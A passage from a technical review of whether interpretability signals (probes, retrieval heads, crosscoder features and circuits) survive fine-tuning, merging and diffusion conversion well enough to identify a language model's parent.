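| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, independent | 0.04–0.08 |

The LLaVA models are versions of Vicuna that also accept images. Their correlation with Vicuna fell when Choi and colleagues probed parent and child with different data, but stayed far above Mistral-7B's. Probes working better at certain depths in every model can't fully explain the high correlations, because Mistral has the same layout of layers and heads and its correlation would have risen too. Mistral is the only independent model in this comparison, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

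Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to stable weights. The average size of the difference in attention-head weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA children, and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. An ordinary weight comparison would therefore have matched these children to Vicuna too. Choi and colleagues add that the best-scoring heads are in the middle and later layers, where fine-tuning changes the weights least. Their evidence is that 16 of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 (80%) are in layers 10 to 31, but those layers contain 69% of all the heads, so chance would put about 14 there.

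It is also unclear whether the scores measure individual heads. The matrix $W_O$ mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector, and Choi and colleagues write that they split the activation after $W_O$ into 32 pieces. If the code does the same, each piece is a block of neighbouring coordinates of the layer's output, with contributions from every head. The correlations would still be evidence of descent, since a child model inherits its parent's coordinates, but they would be weak evidence of what particular heads do.

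Choi and colleagues also tested whether Mistral has the same information in different coordinates. They rotated Vicuna's probes to match Mistral's as closely as possible and applied them to Mistral. The resulting accuracies correlated at 0.31 with Mistral's own Truth Scores, up from 0.10 before the rotation. The researchers conclude that independent models partly share this information. But because they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, some of the increase may come from the fitting itself.

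### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but later layers may not use it. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly notes that a refusal direction's length and rotation do not establish that it controls refusal, so the study also removes the direction and measures how much refusal drops.

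Choi and colleagues went beyond probing by changing the heads' influence. They multiply each head's output by

$$g = 1 + \lambda s,$$

where $s$ is the head's normalized Truth Score and $\lambda$ sets the strength. To test inheritance, they took the scores from the parent and applied them to the child. The table shows the child's accuracy on HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up answers, and POPE, a test of whether an object appears in an image.

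| Child | Source of the scores | Test | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7b | HaluEval | 38.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-7B | POPE | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Vicuna-7B | POPE | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | POPE | 85.1% | 87.3% |

Most of the gains were small, and one child model got slightly worse. Vicuna improved most but still did no better than chance. Its recall, the share of positive cases it caught, rose from 9% to 69% while its precision reached only 49%, so giving the positive answer more often accounted for much of the change. The clearest benefit was in image descriptions, where the share of LLaVA-1.5's sentences that mentioned objects not in the image fell from 23.0% to 17.4%.

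The parent's scores worked about as well as the child's own, as expected under inheritance. Random weights lowered accuracy, so the pattern of the scores matters. The experiment did not test reweighting with an unrelated model's scores, so it shows that the parent's scores can help, but not that they help because of descent. Reweighting also changes every head at once, so it can't show which inherited heads the model relies on.

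The evidence is better for retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text into the answer. A head scores a point when the token it attends to most lies in the relevant passage and the model then outputs that token. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of base models and their variants, including models made by continued pretraining, chat fine-tuning and upcycling. Between model families, the correlations were below 0.1. Switching off the top retrieval heads clearly reduced the models' ability to find a sentence hidden in a long text, while switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm, so the models do use retrieval heads for this task.

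The useful evidence of descent is which attention heads act as retrieval heads. Their presence alone doesn't indicate a shared parent, since *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found them in all four models it examined. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) suggests that chance during pretraining probably decides which heads within a layer can take on the role. If so, a child would keep its parent's pattern, which an independent model would be unlikely to share.

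*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds that the active heads change from token to token as a model writes, so a tester who compares these patterns needs to average the scores over many tokens from the same texts. Anyone can also reorder the heads within a layer without changing the model's function, so the tester may have to match up the heads before comparing them.

### Features and crosscoders

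One activation usually mixes many concepts. Researchers separate them by training a dictionary of features, each with its own direction in activation space, so that a sum of a few features approximates any activation. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of models $A$ and $B$ on the same text and computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\big)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z.$$

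The encoder matrices $W_e$ turn both activations into one list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. From this list, the decoder matrices $W_d$ rebuild the two models' activations as $\hat{x}^A$ and $\hat{x}^B$. Training minimizes the difference between these and the originals. The two models can have different widths because each has its own encoder and decoder.

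Feature $i$ adds a vector $d_i^A$ to the rebuilt activation of model $A$ and $d_i^B$ to that of model $B$. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2}.$$

A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, a value near 1 means it is exclusive to $A$, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to $B$. If $A$'s vector has length 3 and $B$'s has length 1, the value is 0.75. The measure ignores the vectors' directions, so a feature can count as fully shared even if the two models represent it in unrelated directions.

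Crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both activations reduces the training error twice. This hides the small changes that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between a parent and its child, and add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations,

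$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - (W_d^B - W_d^A)\,z_\Delta \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features. They train on about 200 million tokens, including text that the parent and the child each wrote in response to sampled prompts.

They tested the method on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. In all ten, features near the child's end of the scale were linked to the new behaviour. Each of the three earlier crosscoder versions in the comparison succeeded on at most six. To check for false discoveries, they compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all the relative decoder norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

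Many of the apparently new features were already usable in the parent. Kassem and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations while the model runs. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, the parent correctly disagreed, but it agreed when the feature was added. They conclude that fine-tuning made an existing direction active by default. Delta-Crosscoder can show what a developer changed once the parent is known, but it does not test whether one model descends from another, and Kassem and colleagues did not run it on independent models.

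### Shared features between unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures and no known common ancestor. An ordinary crosscoder with 131,072 features found hardly any that were exclusive to one model. On a scale of relative decoder norm from 0 (exclusive to Qwen) to 1 (exclusive to Llama), the 500 features most biased towards Llama averaged 0.89 and the 500 most biased towards Qwen averaged 0.17. On average, then, even the most Llama-specific features had a decoder vector in Qwen about an eighth as long as the one in Llama.

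Their modified version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into Llama-only, Qwen-only and shared features. It fixes each exclusive feature's decoder vector for the other model at zero. The user chooses the share of features that are exclusive, 5% in the main experiment, so that share can't measure how closely two models are related. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that most exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

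Researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the features shared with Qwen that were closest to it, and added up Qwen's vectors for those features, weighted by closeness. Steering Qwen with the result produced very similar flattery. Training favours shared features, so some of the overlap may still be an artefact, but the transfer shows that independent models have corresponding concepts.

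A shared feature is weak evidence of descent unless it is much more common among a model's children than among independent models. If 99% of a model's children and 90% of independent models have a feature, finding it in a suspect model multiplies the odds of descent by only 1.1. The ability to refuse harmful requests is also weak evidence, because independent chat models all have it, even though their refusal directions are no closer than random vectors.

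Rare features are more useful, but they can still have several origins. In Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found an exclusive feature that controls whether the model repeats Chinese Communist Party positions, and it appeared in every training run of the crosscoder. When they compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a similar feature on the DeepSeek side and presented it as a replication in a separate model of Chinese origin. But DeepSeek built that model by training a Qwen3 model on the outputs of its own R1, so it is not independent of Qwen. The feature could have come from Qwen's weights, R1's answers or both, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. A match in meaning alone cannot settle the question, but comparing the feature's direction in the two models would help, because a fine-tuned child normally keeps its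 parent's coordinates.

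## Whether circuits survive fine-tuning and merging

A circuit is a small set of model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that together carry out a particular task. Researchers find circuits by altering components while the model runs and measuring how its answers change. Circuits found this way contain parts that the model uses, which a probe can't guarantee. A tester can look for a parent's circuits in a suspect model if fine-tuning leaves them in place, but if fine-tuning rebuilds them, their absence is not evidence against descent.

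### Testing what a component does

A common example is indirect-object identification. A model given "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" should continue with "Anna". Researchers measure the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben". This difference might be 3 here and −3 on a second prompt, where Anna gives the drink and "Ben" is correct.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes replacing an attention head's output with zeros. Other studies use mean-ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over many prompts. If ablating one head lowers the difference on the first prompt from 3 to 0.5, the head is causally necessary for the behaviour.

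Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. A tester might run the second prompt but replace the head's output with its output from the first. If the difference rises from −3 to 1.5, replacing this one activation has restored 4.5 points of the 6-point gap between the prompts, or 75%.

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a hypothesis about what an activation represents. For example, the head might pass on either the answer or the answer's position in the list of names. To find out which, the tester records the head's output on "Carl and Dana went to the shop. Carl gave a drink to", where the answer is Dana, the second name, and inserts it into the run on the first prompt. The model should then answer "Dana" if the head passes on the name, or "Ben", the second name in the first prompt, if it passes on the position.

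A component can be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads both copy the right name, ablating either one alone leaves the answer intact, but ablating both destroys it. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) therefore tests for both properties. To test necessity, it ablates the circuit's heads step by step and checks whether the task fails. To test sufficiency, it mean-ablates all the heads, restores the circuit's heads step by step and checks whether performance returns.

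Researchers used patching to find a circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results can vary substantially with the prompts and the measure. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to use the same prompts and measure for both.

### Patching a child's activations into its parent

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, extended patching from two prompts to two models. The procedure has four steps.

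1. Give the parent and the child the same prompt, and store the child's activation at a chosen component and token position.
2. Run the parent on the prompt again, overwriting its activation at the same place with the stored one.
3. Let the parent's remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for many prompts, and compute how much of the gap between the models the patch closes:

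$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{parent}}}{a_{\text{child}} - a_{\text{parent}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy. If the parent is right 66% of the time, the child 82% and the patched parent 74%, the patch recovers half of the improvement.

Their task was entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F"), and the model must say what one of them contains, so guessing among the boxes is right 14% of the time. They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic with full fine-tuning.

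To find Llama-7B's circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which changes only the signal that one component sends to another. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards, which gave 90 heads. They dropped those that contributed less than 1%, leaving 72 of the model's 1,024. They then mean-ablated every head outside these 72 in all four models.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only | Share kept |
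|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (parent) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same size scored at most 0.01. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so fine-tuning seems to have added heads to the circuit without replacing it. Interchange interventions showed that the circuit mainly tracks the position of the correct object, and that each group of heads has the same role in all four models.

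Some of these heads may serve a general function across tasks, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for all six tasks it studied. One of them directs more of its attention to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do.

Prakash and colleagues patched activations from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B to locate the source of the improvement. Patching the heads that fetch the right object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy, and patching the heads that transmit the object's position also helped substantially. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

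The full recovery is weaker evidence about the source of the improvement than it seems, because the fetching heads are the last stage of the circuit and their outputs already include whatever the child's earlier layers do better. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about activation patching in general. It instead copies a component's weights from the fine-tuned model into its parent and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's internal state this reproduces. For instruction following, this method located sources in the early layers and found that middle layers gather and route their signals. Patching weights also bears more directly on whether one model descends from another.

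Prakash and colleagues found that three fine-tuned models kept their parent's circuit. They studied only one task and did not test an unrelated model, so their results don't show whether such a model would lack the circuit.

### When the child's layers don't fit the parent

A successful patch requires both models to represent information in compatible ways. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how well the two fit by cutting models at about 60% of their depth and combining early layers from one with late layers from the other. $Y(U,L)$ is the advantage, in logits, of the token the child prefers over the token the parent prefers, with early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. Subscript $P$ stands for the parent and $C$ for the child. The effect of installing the child's late layers is

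$$\Delta_P = Y(U_P,L_C)-Y(U_P,L_P), \qquad \Delta_C = Y(U_C,L_C)-Y(U_C,L_P),$$

measured on the parent's early layers and on the child's. If $\Delta_C-\Delta_P$ is near zero, the child's late layers work equally well on either. A positive value means that they depend on the child's own early layers.

Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, this difference ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 logits. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune, added 3.43 logits when run on the parent's early layers and 3.28 on its own. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, however, the instruction-tuned models' late layers added 2.44 logits on their own early layers but only 0.76 on the base models'. A model's late layers can therefore lose about two thirds of their effect when combined with its parent's early layers, so a poor fit doesn't rule out descent.

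The fit also depends on details of the training. Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical answers, but requested the answer format in ordinary language for one model and with an invented code for the other. Learning the code increased the child's dependence on its own early layers by 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhou tested whether a rotation of the coordinates could explain the poor fit in the instruction-tuned pairs by fitting the rotation that best aligned each base with its child. The average difference barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. This is expected if the child descends from the base, since a child starts with its parent's coordinates.

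Other studies also found that parts of related models can work together. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the first 8 layers of the base model Apertus to the remaining 24 from its fine-tuned version. The combined model did at least as well as the base on a test of judging authorship. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching only 16 directions of one layer's activations into the base recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. These were the directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Patching the coordinates that describe periodic patterns in the activations raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

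Simply moving activations between models can also disturb the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this when testing whether a patch changes the digit carried in a sum. It measures the effect of patching in activations from a problem with the opposite carry, then subtracts the effect of patching in activations from the same problem. On 15 pairs of problems, the tests did not isolate a separate component for the carry.

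### Fine-tuning on a task the parent can't do

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies used tasks the original model could already do, such as indirect-object problems, of which GPT-2 gets about 98% right. They instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on additions and subtractions within 300 rose from 18% to about 80%.

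They treated a circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Patching every edge would take too long, so they estimated each edge's effect from gradients:

$$\text{score} = \left|(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L\right|.$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations for the original problem and an altered one, the $e_k$ are $m=5$ points between them, and $L$ is the loss. The circuit consists of the 5% of edges with the highest scores. On every task, before and after fine-tuning, it reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance.

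Between successive checkpoints, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and most edge changes were in the middle layers. The earliest layers hardly changed. The pattern held for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and for models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by changing connections.

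Part of the difference between nodes and edges comes from how changes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a node with twelve edges can lose eleven and still count as unchanged. The change rate also averages over successive checkpoints, so an edge that drops below the 5% cutoff and later returns counts as two changes, even though it is in the circuits of both the parent and the finished child.

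The edge changes are useful for choosing which layers to give extra LoRA capacity. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave it to the five layers whose edges changed most, Pythia's accuracy within 300 rose to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave it to five random layers.

Their results are compatible with Prakash and colleagues' findings. Prakash and colleagues' entity-tracking test kept 72 heads and ablated the others, but left the connections among the 72 free to change. Both studies would be right if fine-tuning mostly keeps a circuit's components and changes how they connect. A tester looking for inherited circuits would then do better to compare components than connections.

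### Converting a model to diffusion

A more drastic kind of further training turns an autoregressive model, which predicts tokens from left to right, into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Dream with its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with its parent, Llama-2-7b.

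Indirect-object identification and choosing a year later than a given one depend mostly on earlier text. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling asks for the missing text between two passages. For each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both models got right and selected each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges with the same gradient method. The table gives the approximate number of edges that parent and child shared, calculated from the published overlap scores, and the average layer of each circuit.

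| Task | Shared edges, Qwen and Dream | Shared edges, Llama-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Average layer, Llama-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganizes circuits for other tasks. The circuits' depths support this better than their shared edges do. Circuits for Countdown and infilling moved about ten layers earlier in both model families, while the indirect-object circuit moved slightly later. But Qwen and Dream shared more edges on infilling than on the indirect-object task, so the number of shared edges does not separate the two kinds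 of task.

Ablating the shared edges of the indirect-object circuit cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. Edges that score highly in both models are probably the most important ones, so this result shows that the model relies on the shared edges but not where they came from.

On Countdown, Dream kept only 16 of its parent's top 1,000 edges, so a tester who examined only this task could easily call the two models independent. Kong and colleagues also do not report the overlap between two independent models. That overlap need not be zero, because an edge between, say, the MLPs of layers 3 and 5 exists in every model with the same number of layers, whereas attention heads are numbered arbitrarily.

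### A computation that appears after pretraining

A circuit that the base model lacks could help identify a more recent ancestor. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a possible example in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

The base model answered yes in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not distinguish the two. The instruction-tuned model gave no false alarms and detected 10.8% of weak injections. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

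The researchers then replaced the output of each MLP after the injection point with its average output without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection in the instruction-tuned model from 39.0% to 24.2% at a higher injection strength. This MLP was also the only component that significantly increased reports of an injected thought when its activation was patched from a run with an injection into one without. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

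The version with refusal removed also relied on the layer-45 MLP, but the base model did not. The researchers found a feature in that MLP that pushes the model towards answering "No" and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. This pattern was clear in both later versions and much weaker in the base. According to the paper's abstract, the circuit is absent from base models, but the feature's behaviour suggests the base had a weak version of it.

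A suspect model that relies on layer 45 in this way resembles the instruction-tuned model more than the base, which suggests that the instruction-tuned model is its nearer ancestor. Circuits already present in the base can't distinguish the two, because any model fine-tuned from the base may inherit them.

Separate training runs from the same base may well produce the same circuit, in which case the inference fails. The ability also appeared in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Applying this training directly to OLMo's base model produced the ability too, to some extent with every type of training data the researchers tried. Training Gemma's base this way also gave above-chance detection. Comparing where these separately trained versions carry out the computation would show whether a circuit at layer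 45 identifies a particular ancestor or only a kind of training.

### Circuits in merged models

Models fine-tuned from the same base have nearly the same weights, so merging them probably preserves the circuits they all inherited. A circuit that only one parent learned is more likely to be lost, because averaging dilutes the weight changes that created it. Those are also the circuits that could distinguish a merge's parents from other models fine-tuned from that base.

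In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested this with two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT. One sorts medical prompts into four levels of harm, and the other refuses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used four methods to merge the two models in equal proportions.

They also searched each model for a minimal set of attention heads that preserved its performance when they mean-ablated all the others. This set contained 76 of the harm grader's 104 heads and 63 of the refuser's. The table's last two columns show how many of the grader's 76 heads are also in each merge's set, and how many would be expected if the merge's heads were chosen at random. Both are calculated from the published head counts.

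| Model | Harm-level accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Grader's heads in the set | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 76 | – |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 46 | 46 |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 42 | 47 |
| Slerp | 12.9% | 81.2% | 49 | 48 |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 37 | 39 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 47 | 44 |

The merged models kept most of the refuser's ability to refuse but lost nearly all of the grader's ability to grade harm. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other. But the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the grader's in every layer, and it dominated the merges. Retraining the refuser on a data set as small as the grader's did not restore harm grading. Three merging methods still scored at most 10.5% on it, and DARE with TIES reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2%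 of jailbreaks.

The merges kept 49–65% of the grader's heads. As the last two columns show, that is about what random selection would give, and so is the overlap between the two parents. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that the merges inherited the grader's heads, although Choudhary and colleagues conclude from it that a head can remain in place while its merged weights stop doing its job. The overlaps may be no higher because many different sets of heads work equally well. The search found one set per model, and the researchers caution against treating its exact positions as definitive.

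The accuracy scores also can't show whether a merged model has lost the ability to recognize harm, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model's activations still represent the harm level.

Merging seems to affect some layers more than others. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging translation models suppressed features specific to one language, especially in the upper layers. Sun and colleagues used their weight-patching scores to decide how to combine models component by component, which gave the best average performance in their tests. If that result holds up, developers could deliberately protect a parent's circuits.

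Choudhary and colleagues did not patch activations between the parents and the merges. To do this, researchers could first find each parent's circuit for its own task and test whether those heads are still sufficient in the merge. They could then patch each parent's activations into the merge on the same prompts and measure how much of the lost ability returns. As controls, they could apply the same patches from the base, from an independent model, and from a sibling fine-tuned on the same task but left out of the merge. If the sibling's activations restored as much of the ability as the real parent's, the circuit would identify the task and the shared base but not the parent.

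## Whether a shared circuit identifies a particular parent

A circuit can serve as a fingerprint if it persists in a model's children and differs among independent models. Prakash and colleagues' study of entity tracking tested only the first condition. Both conditions matter because, as with a shared feature, a match multiplies the odds of descent by

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{child})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{independent model})}.$$

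If the circuits match for 60% of children and 5% of independent models, a match multiplies the odds of descent by 12 and a mismatch by 0.42. But finding circuits is error-prone. If errors hide half of the matches in children, a match multiplies the odds by only 6 and a mismatch by 0.74, so a mismatch is weak evidence against descent.

### Prompts that imitate a suppressed circuit

*CircuitPrint*, a paper at ICML 2026, proposes a way to use circuits as fingerprints when the tester can only send prompts to the suspect. Using the parent's weights, the owner traces the circuit behind a particular prediction and looks for the "supernodes" within it that cause the prediction. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses this word for groups of features that share a concept. Grouping features this way makes circuits with thousands of nodes easier to read.

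The owner then writes trigger prompts that have the same internal effect as suppressing the supernodes. For example, if a group of features makes the model continue a sentence with "Anna", a trigger might use wording that suppresses those features, so that the model answers "Ben". The owner then sends the triggers to the suspect model and checks whether its output shifts in the same way.

ProFLingo generates prompts that draw distinctive responses from a model and its derivatives, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026). *CircuitPrint* also uses prompts but chooses them by their effect on a circuit, on the theory that fine-tuning leaves the circuit in place.

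The paper's abstract claims that the method substantially outperforms existing ones and survives aggressive fine-tuning and merging, but it gives no figures. The lay summary calls a model's underlying logic an "indestructible signature". Other experiments contradict the lay summary's description, since Dream kept almost none of its parent's Countdown circuit and Choudhary and colleagues' merged models could hardly grade harm.

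Showing that a signal survives fine-tuning is also easier than finding out how often an independent model would respond to the same triggers. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that tests on fine-tuned children can give a false sense of safety.

### Equally accurate models with different heads

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether independent models differ. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models that have the same architecture and were trained with a single recipe but different random seeds. All six solve indirect-object prompts almost perfectly.

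For each model, He and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name appears twice, and therefore have different answers. They patched the last-token outputs of a set of attention heads from one prompt into the model's run on the other. A patch succeeds if the model then prefers the answer to the prompt that the outputs came from. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table lists each head by layer and number, so 8.4 is head 4 of layer 8.

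| Model | Task accuracy | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate of that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

The number of heads is a poor way to identify a parent. GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two, but GPT-2 small also had a different training recipe. The five seed models need the same number unless the threshold is raised to 95%, when two of them need three. At that threshold, one model also went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, with little change in accuracy. Further training could therefore change a child's number of heads too.

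The heads' positions are more informative. Each seed model has exactly one sufficient pair out of 10,296 possible, and no two models have the same one. When each seed model in turn is treated as the parent and the other five models as suspects, the parent's pair fails in all 25 comparisons. That is encouraging, but even 25 independent trials without an error would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 11%, and these comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same six models.

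Head numbers are arbitrary, so two independent models that each use one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10 would match on both numbers by chance only once in 144 cases. An ordinary fine-tuned child keeps its parent's numbering, so a match is strong evidence. But if someone has shuffled the heads within each layer, the tester can compare only the layers, and a match there is weak evidence because four of the five seed models use layers 8 and 10. He and colleagues compared only independent models, not fine-tuned children.

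*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared models that differ more, namely Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu picked groups of attention heads by what they attend to, ablated each group and measured the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on four tasks. The table shows the most important group for each task and model.

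| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token heads (−82) | heads attending to the repeated name (−32) | heads attending to the correct name (−18) |
| Later year | heads attending to the start year (−69) | same kind, but only the margin shrinks | previous-token heads (−6) |
| Next item in a sequence | heads picked for attending to the current item (−38) | same kind (−81) | previous-token heads (−58) |
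| Which city a person lives in | heads attending to the city, after filtering (−16) | previous-token heads (−32) | previous-token heads (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells have the same main group with the same effect size. In five cells the main group is previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, so this comparison distinguishes those cells only by effect size. On the city task, OLMo and OLMoE rely on the same kind of head to a similar degree. They are also the two most similar models in the study, with related training data and similar architectures. Two models can therefore rely on the same kind of head without sharing any weights.

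Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. OLMo lost 81 points on sequences, but ablating five random heads in the same layer lowered its score by 57.5 points on average. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of indirect-object prompts, whereas He and colleagues measured 99.6%. Wang, Hu and colleagues' result agrees with the higher figure, so Xu's prompts probably didn't suit GPT-2 small.

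### Several valid circuits in one model

Comparing the circuits of two models assumes that each model has one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mostly with experiments on GPT-2. They look for circuits that can do a task alone, with every other connection, or edge, set to zero. Their search learns which of about 32,500 edges to keep. To find a second circuit, they run the search again with a penalty for using the first circuit's edges.

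On indirect-object prompts, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both of which chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although random selection would give only about 46 shared edges. On eight other tasks the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. The penalty does not fully explain the differences, because twenty searches without it, each from a different random starting point, produced circuits of about 990 edges that had only 20 edges in common.

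When Chen and colleagues kept only a core of 11 edges that recurred across circuits, accuracy stayed above 90%. They also found a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, that reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. Cutting any one of these three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. When they treated the two word orders of the prompts as separate tasks, they found good circuits without the core, so they conclude that no part of it is indispensable.

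Even this core depends on how one defines a circuit. He and colleagues looked for heads that can switch the model's answer while the rest of the model keeps working, and the three they found sufficient in GPT-2 small don't include head 10.7. Chen and colleagues looked for edges that can produce the answer on their own.

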